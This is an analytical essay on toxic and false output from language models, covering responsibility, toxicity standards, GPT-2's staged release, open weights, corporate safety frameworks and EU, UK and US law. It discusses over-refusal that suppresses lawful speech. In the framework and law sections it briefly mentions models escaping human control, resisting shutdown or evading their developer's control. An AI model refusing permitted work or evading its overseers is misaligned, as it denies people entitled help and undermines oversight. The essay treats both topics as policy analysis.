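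In "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton used this distinction to argue that pornography can subordinate women as well as cause them harm later. On Langton's account, speech subordinates people when it ranks them as inferior, deprives them of powers or makes discrimination against them legitimate. The speaker needs authority to do this. A city official who puts up a "Whites only" sign helps create segregation, while a teenager who scrawls the same words on a wall lacks that authority.

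This account is hard to apply to language models because they may have neither intentions nor authority. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites work by Reto Gubelmann, who argues that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, and by Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale, who conclude that the models lack illocution.

However, an organisation can supply what the model lacks. A bank's software can close an account by sending a letter that no employee has read, because the bank has authorised the software to act for it. If an employer's chatbot tells applicants that people of their religion need not apply, the employer has turned them away, whatever the model did or didn't mean. Grok's praise of Hitler is a harder case. xAI had not authorised Grok to express such views, and the company removed posts, so it is more natural to accuse xAI of carelessness than of subordination.

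*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies Austin's distinction to language models. It treats stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts a system performs, and harm as their effect. For example, saying that bisexual people are "messed up" demeans them, while saying that bisexuality isn't real erases them. This distinction is useful for testing because researchers can identify the act in the text but have to study people to learn its effects.

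This approach has two weaknesses. It defines illocution by its purpose but doesn't establish that a model has purposes of its own. It also treats generating the text as enough to strengthen a harmful social hierarchy. By that definition, a demeaning sentence that one user reads and immediately deletes has already done harm. But showing that the sentence left anyone worse off requires evidence.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) depends less on the speaker. Waldron argues that members of vulnerable groups need to go about their lives confident that others accept them as equals. Visible hate speech, such as a poster on a street corner, undermines that confidence and with it their dignity, by which he means their standing in society. He distinguishes this harm from hurt feelings, which he thinks the law should not try to prevent.

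Machine-written posts can cause this harm without meaning anything. If a Muslim family finds a local forum full of demands that they leave, they may not know that one person with a chatbot wrote them all. They lose the same confidence they would lose if fifty neighbours had written the posts, and the threat looks much larger than it is. Bender and colleagues describe a related danger, in which extremists fill a message board with generated posts so that a new recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people.

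If the family knew that a machine had written the posts, they would have less reason to fear their neighbours, though they would still learn what the forum's owners tolerate. Waldron's theory also explains little about an insult in a private chat. The insult may be cruel, but nobody else sees it, so it doesn't change how secure a whole group feels in public. The theory therefore explains the harm of public bots and fake accounts better than the harm of abusive private conversations.

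### How responsibility divides

If a model cannot be responsible for its words, the responsibility lies with people and companies. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) note that it would be strange to hold manufacturers of kitchen knives responsible for knife crimes, even though kitchen knives account for at least half of them. They suggest judging a technology by whether it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. They conclude that language models do, and propose oversight based on the rules for dangerous biological research.

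The comparison with pathogens seems too strong for toxic text and fake news, since most documented influence operations that used language models reached few people. The comparison with knives understates the responsibility of a company that hosts a chatbot. A knife maker's involvement ends with the sale, but the company runs the model for every request and can make it refuse. An open-weight model is more like a knife, though its developer still chose how to train it.

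Moral responsibility depends largely on what each party could foresee and control, so it is shared differently for each kind of output. When a model produces abuse that nobody asked for, the user has usually done nothing wrong, while the developer controlled the training and the deployer controlled the system prompt. If a bank told its chatbot to imitate customers' tone and the chatbot began to swear at them, the bank would bear much of the responsibility, provided the developer had warned the bank how the model might respond.

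When a user requests a false article, the user bears the main responsibility for the lie. That doesn't excuse the developer, because one party's blame doesn't cancel another's. Compliance also varies widely between developers in InfoOps Bench, which suggests that whether a model complies depends partly on its developer's choices.

A user who asks an honest question bears the least responsibility. The user may have a duty to check important answers, but that duty is weaker if the company advertises its chatbot as a reliable source. If a propagandist planted the falsehood, the propagandist deserves most of the blame. The developer and the deployer share the rest, and how much each bears depends on whether the falsehood came from the training data or from a search.

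The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict how the machines will behave. No engineer at xAI could have predicted the exact wording of Grok's posts. But people can be responsible for a foreseeable kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. A dog owner who knows that the dog bites can be responsible without knowing whom it will bite. Researchers had been publishing measurements of toxic output for years before Grok's posts, so the general risk was foreseeable.

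Weidinger and colleagues place much of the responsibility on developers for practical reasons. Research quickly turns into products, few outsiders have the skill, computing power and access to find problems first, and the same organisation often trains the model and builds the application. Open-weight models have since made outside testing easier, but outsiders still cannot inspect the training of most commercial models.

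### Disagreement about what is toxic

Critics point out that developers have no agreed standard of toxicity to apply. "Queer" was once widely considered a slur, but many LGBT people now use it to describe themselves. Caste discrimination is a serious problem in India, but a test designed around American categories would miss it. Bender and colleagues call automated definitions of toxicity "necessarily political". They cite evidence that men and women assess online sexual harassment differently, so any such definition will match some people's judgments and conflict with others'.

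Developers still have reason to set a standard for acceptable language, because a model without one will reproduce the norms of whoever wrote its training data. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey that Bender and colleagues cite, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Leaving GPT-2 without a standard would have favoured those groups' ideas of acceptable language.

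People also disagree less about some cases than others. Whether a joke about a religion is acceptable may depend on local custom, but whether a threat to kill a named person is acceptable does not. A developer can block the threat everywhere and be much more cautious about blocking the joke. Developers could also adapt the standard to each user, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to a person's identity raises problems of stereotyping and privacy.

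### Free expression and the power of companies

A more serious objection is that refusals can suppress lawful speech. In many countries, people have the right to mock a religion, argue harshly against immigration or dispute official figures. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an unpopular opinion may turn out to be true, and that even a false one forces people to remember why they disagree with it. A chatbot that declines to write anything offensive or unconfirmed would obstruct some of this discussion.

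One reply is that a refusal silences nobody, since users can still write the text themselves and have no right to help with it. This is convincing when one company among many declines a request. It is less convincing if a few companies supply the tools that most people write with and they all avoid the same subjects. Readers also have an interest in what a chatbot will discuss. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a model that avoids hate speech by refusing to discuss the Holocaust would help erase shared knowledge. The techniques that make a model decline to write propaganda can also make it decline to write accurate criticism of a government.

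Researchers seem to have given this problem less attention than the harms that refusals are meant to prevent. *Navigating LLM Ethics* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 192 papers on the ethics of language models. It lists 13 under misinformation, seven under abuse and hate speech, and only one under censorship, although "censorship" was among its search terms. The imbalance may be smaller than this suggests, because legal scholars often write about "free speech" instead, which was not a search term.

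The better reply to the objection is that a chatbot can do more than refuse or obey. If a user wants a polemic against immigration with an invented crime figure, the chatbot can write the polemic, leave out the figure and explain why. The explanation is important because quietly weakening the argument would misrepresent the user's view and show them less respect than openly declining to include the figure.

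Some critics also object to the word "ethical" because it can give a company's preferences the appearance of moral authority. A company that blocks a political joke on ethical grounds implies that users were wrong to want it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that trying to make a model's language more ethical involves value judgments that could be mistaken, or illegitimate without a proper process. These judgments may also go out of date. Both Bender and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues fear that models will preserve old social norms after society has moved on, and a company's list of unacceptable opinions could do the same.

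Calling this a performance problem would not reduce this power. A company that decides which answers are "high quality" makes many of the same choices, but fewer people question its right to make them. Weidinger and colleagues want a broad range of people, including those whom the models affect, to help set the standards. That would make the choices more legitimate, but only if the participants could overrule the company. A panel that the company selects and can ignore would mostly protect the company from criticism.

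Companies could answer part of the objection by calling a problem "ethical" only when they can identify who would be harmed and explain how, as they can with a false accusation against a politician. They usually cannot do this when they stop a chatbot from swearing, because they are choosing a tone that suits their customers. They have every right to make that choice, but they should call it a product decision.

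## What developers owe before and after release, and what the law requires

A developer has the most control over a model before release. After release, the developer can still correct or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. How a model is released therefore limits what the developer can later do about toxic text and fake news.

### GPT-2's staged release

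When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version with less than a tenth of the parameters. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

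In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals and checking for misuse between releases. Cornell researchers asked readers to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
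| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave the small difference in credibility between the last two versions as a reason for releasing the largest. That is a fair argument for the final release, but it also means that the version released in August already had most of the measured gain, so holding back the full model for another three months probably prevented little.

OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Their account of the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reports that they found people who talked about misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. Most of the talk had died down by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the researchers think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion.

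This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments, which don't plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and so showed that extremists could use it. OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" was based on nine months of observation and didn't measure what the model could do.

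Many researchers thought the announcement was mainly publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering stunt. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up has its own risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many researchers also felt the secrecy made OpenAI's work harder to replicate and verify.

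Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the most developed argument for full release in "OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model", published in The Gradient. Zhang separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that software can alter photographs are harder to fool. Zhang therefore argues that publishing a text generator protects the public better than hiding it. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

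The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social media to learn what is true. Zhang's argument also covers only deception. Someone who receives a hundred abusive messages is not helped by knowing that a machine can write them. General suspicion also does harm, since readers trust even accurate headlines less when they carry an AI label.

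Other critics doubted that the delay achieved anything. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, said that withholding the model slowed detection research more than it slowed copying, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay as a precedent, arguing that researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that somebody had to create them.

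Nobody can settle whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity, because a company can be worried and enjoy the attention at the same time. There is better evidence on what the delay achieved. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it could delay others by months at most. Willison (2024) points out in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for around $20. The delay did let outside researchers study the full model before the public had it, which was useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

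### Hosted models and open weights

How a model is released determines who can act when something goes wrong. GPT-2's final release was a set of weights that anyone could download, while most commercial chatbots run on the company's servers and users reach them over the internet.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misuse | The company can log and review requests | Only the person running the model sees them |
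| Correcting a fault | The company can change the model or system prompt for everyone | The company can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
| Withdrawing the model | The company can switch it off | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Independent study | Outsiders depend on the access the company allows | Anyone can examine the model and repeat a test on the same version |

In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape allegation against her. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

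A company can also lose this control by accident. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) mentions Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer planned to offer a hosted version before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

This comparison understates the benefits of open weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that people can adapt an open model to languages with too little text to train one from scratch. Much of the research on toxic output and state propaganda also depended on open models, because researchers needed to retrain them or examine their internals. A hosted model's owner can also block criticism of a government as easily as it can block abuse.

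Companies that publish a model's weights should at least test the model as an attacker would use it. Measuring how often an open-weight model refuses is not enough, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and recommends fine-tuning the model during testing if the company plans to release them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) permits the release of weights if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

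A developer may argue that one more open model adds little danger when propagandists already have several. For fake news, this is often true. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks both accept a version of the argument. Google considers what other public models can do, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. But each company can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others, until the least careful one sets the standard. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to announce when it relaxes its safeguards and to remain more protective than the competitor.

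### A developer's duties, from testing to outside access

Before release, a developer should find out what the model does when people provoke it, ask it for propaganda or ask it about the news. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model against its list of dangerous capabilities before the first external release. To assess manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change what people believe and do, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

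These tests look for severe harm, so a chatbot that insults its users or repeats one false news story in four could pass them. The policies also barely cover testing after small changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under OpenAI's framework, such models ordinarily need no further safety measures if the original model was below the danger threshold and there is no reason to expect a large gain in capability. That may be sensible for weapons risks, but fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can make a model malicious without making it more capable.

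A company's published usage rules list what it will not allow customers to do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying and prohibits using them to manipulate political views. But a published rule doesn't stop a model from complying with a prohibited request. In InfoOps Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models promoted about half of the state-linked claims. The company may also be unable to tell who is breaking the rule, because a resident and a foreign agent can send the same request for a post about a hospital closure.

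A deployer also has to check changes to the system prompt. After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These measures did not prevent the antisemitic posts in July, which xAI blamed on old code. Reviewing deliberate edits will not catch this kind of fault, so the deployer has to test the complete text that reaches the model.

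Such a test can be small, because a bad instruction can make toxic replies far more common than usual. If a change makes one reply in a hundred toxic in hostile threads, 300 test replies in such threads have a 95% chance of including at least one toxic reply. A company could run the test before every update, then release the new version to a small share of users before everyone else.

After release, the developer can look for misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring and blocking safeguards among the company's protections, and OpenAI's investigators search for influence operations. Monitoring requires a company to scan private conversations, which users may reasonably dislike. It also tends to find suspicious customers rather than false answers. To find false answers given to honest customers, a company has to check ordinary answers against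 reliable sources.

When investigators find a propagandist, they can ban the account. Google DeepMind includes account moderation and user verification in its list of possible safeguards. A ban does little to stop the operator if opening a new account is easy or an open-weight model would work instead. Verifying identities would make returning harder, but it would also expose dissidents and abuse victims who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

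Companies should also report serious incidents, so that others can avoid them and victims can respond. Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google decides whether a case meets this high bar, and a chatbot that gave thousands of voters the wrong deadline probably would not. The newsletter *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes the whole policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

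Outside researchers can provide some of that accountability if they have access. OpenAI says it will work with third parties to test a model's tracked capabilities when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and when this is "available and feasible". The company therefore decides when outsiders test these capabilities, which do not include persuasion. Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Such a board would reduce that fear, but it would need funding and the power to make companies cooperate.

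### Two companies' views of persuasion

The largest developers decide which risks can delay a release, and they disagree about whether persuasion should be one of them. OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" in any category after adding safeguards. In 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, on the grounds that o1's arguments were about as persuasive as people's but no more persuasive than those of top human writers.

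On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It now tracks a risk only if that risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. The company can measure the relevant capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
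5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not address each one. The first two seem easy to meet, since researchers have measured large effects in controlled conversations. Severity, defined by deaths and money, is the main obstacle. A campaign against vaccination could kill thousands of people, but slowly enough that health authorities would have time to respond. The definition also leaves out much of what people fear from propaganda, such as a manipulated election, which might kill nobody but is hard to reverse.

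OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as common standards for recording where content came from. None of these measures commits the company to holding back a model that is too persuasive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

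Later evidence strengthens the objection. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models that could out-persuade elite debaters, and such models might have scored "high" under the old framework. But hidden persuasion had a weak effect in the eight-week experiment, which supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is a different kind of danger from a biological weapon.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction on 22 September 2025, when it added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that this level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts.

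Google kept this level in the version of its framework published on 17 April 2026, but it describes the research as nascent and labels the level "exploratory". The same version introduced lower warning levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, covering weapons and models that might escape human control but not manipulation. Google also recommends no more than moderate security for a highly manipulative model's weights, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion reflects much the same reasoning, and the companies disagree more about whether to keep testing for persuasion than about how dangerous it is.

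OpenAI may change its position again. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The concerns it stated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* were about hacking, namely a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's new model Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed the model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

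### European law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that companies cannot change as they can their own policies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

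A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of large populations through deception or personalised targeting. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess this risk for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks it. But occasional insults and wrong answers about the news would rarely count as systemic risks, so the Act leaves most of them to other laws.

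The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or public debate. This can cover false news that is legal to publish. Because the duty falls on the platform, it applies more clearly to a chatbot that posts on X than to one that answers a single user in a separate app. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

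These duties depend on companies reporting their own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. If regulators accept that argument, a platform could no longer avoid scrutiny of its chatbot by leaving it out of the report.

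The Commission opened an investigation of Grok's role on X in January 2026, after users had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The investigation was still open in early December. Such images of children are clearly illegal, so this should be an easier case than antisemitic text or false news. If it takes this long, or ends without consequences, the law is unlikely to deter companies when people disagree about what is harmful. Vergnolle also mentions that the US government has pressed the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

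National criminal law can apply to text more directly. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's post about the gas chambers to an existing investigation of X. But laws against offensive speech can also protect the powerful. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked Grok posts that prosecutors said insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A company that promises to obey local law everywhere will sometimes have to suppress political criticism.

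### Ofcom's position in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms and search services to protect users from illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the Act covers machine-written posts shared by users just as it covers human-written ones, and that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. A chatbot that doesn't search the web and whose replies go only to the person using it could fall outside the Act. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

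The Act covers illegal hatred, but it does not require platforms to remove false news in general. However, a person commits an offence if they send a message they know to be false and intend it to cause non-trivial harm. Because the offence depends on what the sender knows and intends, a propagandist who orders a fake report of a riot could commit it by sending the report, but a chatbot that repeats the report to an honest user could not.

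Ofcom began investigating X over Grok's images in January 2026. By October it was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspect content faster, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X dealt with illegal hate and terrorist material. Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Reviewing reports faster helps after harmful content appears but doesn't stop the chatbot from generating more.

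### Defamation suits

People falsely accused by a chatbot can sue for defamation. In the best-known American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely claimed that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, but in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company. The court found that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had soon established that the claim was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

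The reasoning may not protect companies in every case. Warnings become less convincing as companies advertise their chatbots as reliable and people stop checking the answers. Some plaintiffs can also point to clearer losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

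A regional court in Hamburg, Germany, was stricter in September 2025, when it issued an interim order against xAI after Grok had falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The outcome may have differed from the Walters case partly because a public post on a company's account is easier to attribute to that company than a private answer with a warning underneath.

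Defamation law gives developers a reason to take special care with accusations against named people and organisations. It usually doesn't help a large group, such as all Muslims or all immigrants, because no individual can show that the statement was about them. It also doesn't cover a false election date or an invented petition, which may mislead thousands of people without damaging anyone's reputation.

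### Federal purchasing and state safety laws in the United States

The First Amendment protects most hateful and false speech in the United States, so the federal government has little power to ban such output directly, but it can choose which models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two conditions for language models purchased by federal agencies. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

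The truthfulness condition applies directly to false news, but it protects government users, not the public. The neutrality condition is harder to apply because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, which is a contested political judgment. A developer may train its model not to demean a minority in order to prevent harm, and an official may see that training as bias. Vendors can meet the condition partly by disclosing their system prompts and test results. Buyers can at least examine these, so they are a better guide than a company's assurance that its model is neutral.

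California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, barely cover toxic text or fake news. Both require the largest developers to publish safety policies and report critical incidents. But SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York amended its law to follow California's approach, so neither law would require a developer to report that its chatbot had given a million voters the wrong election date.
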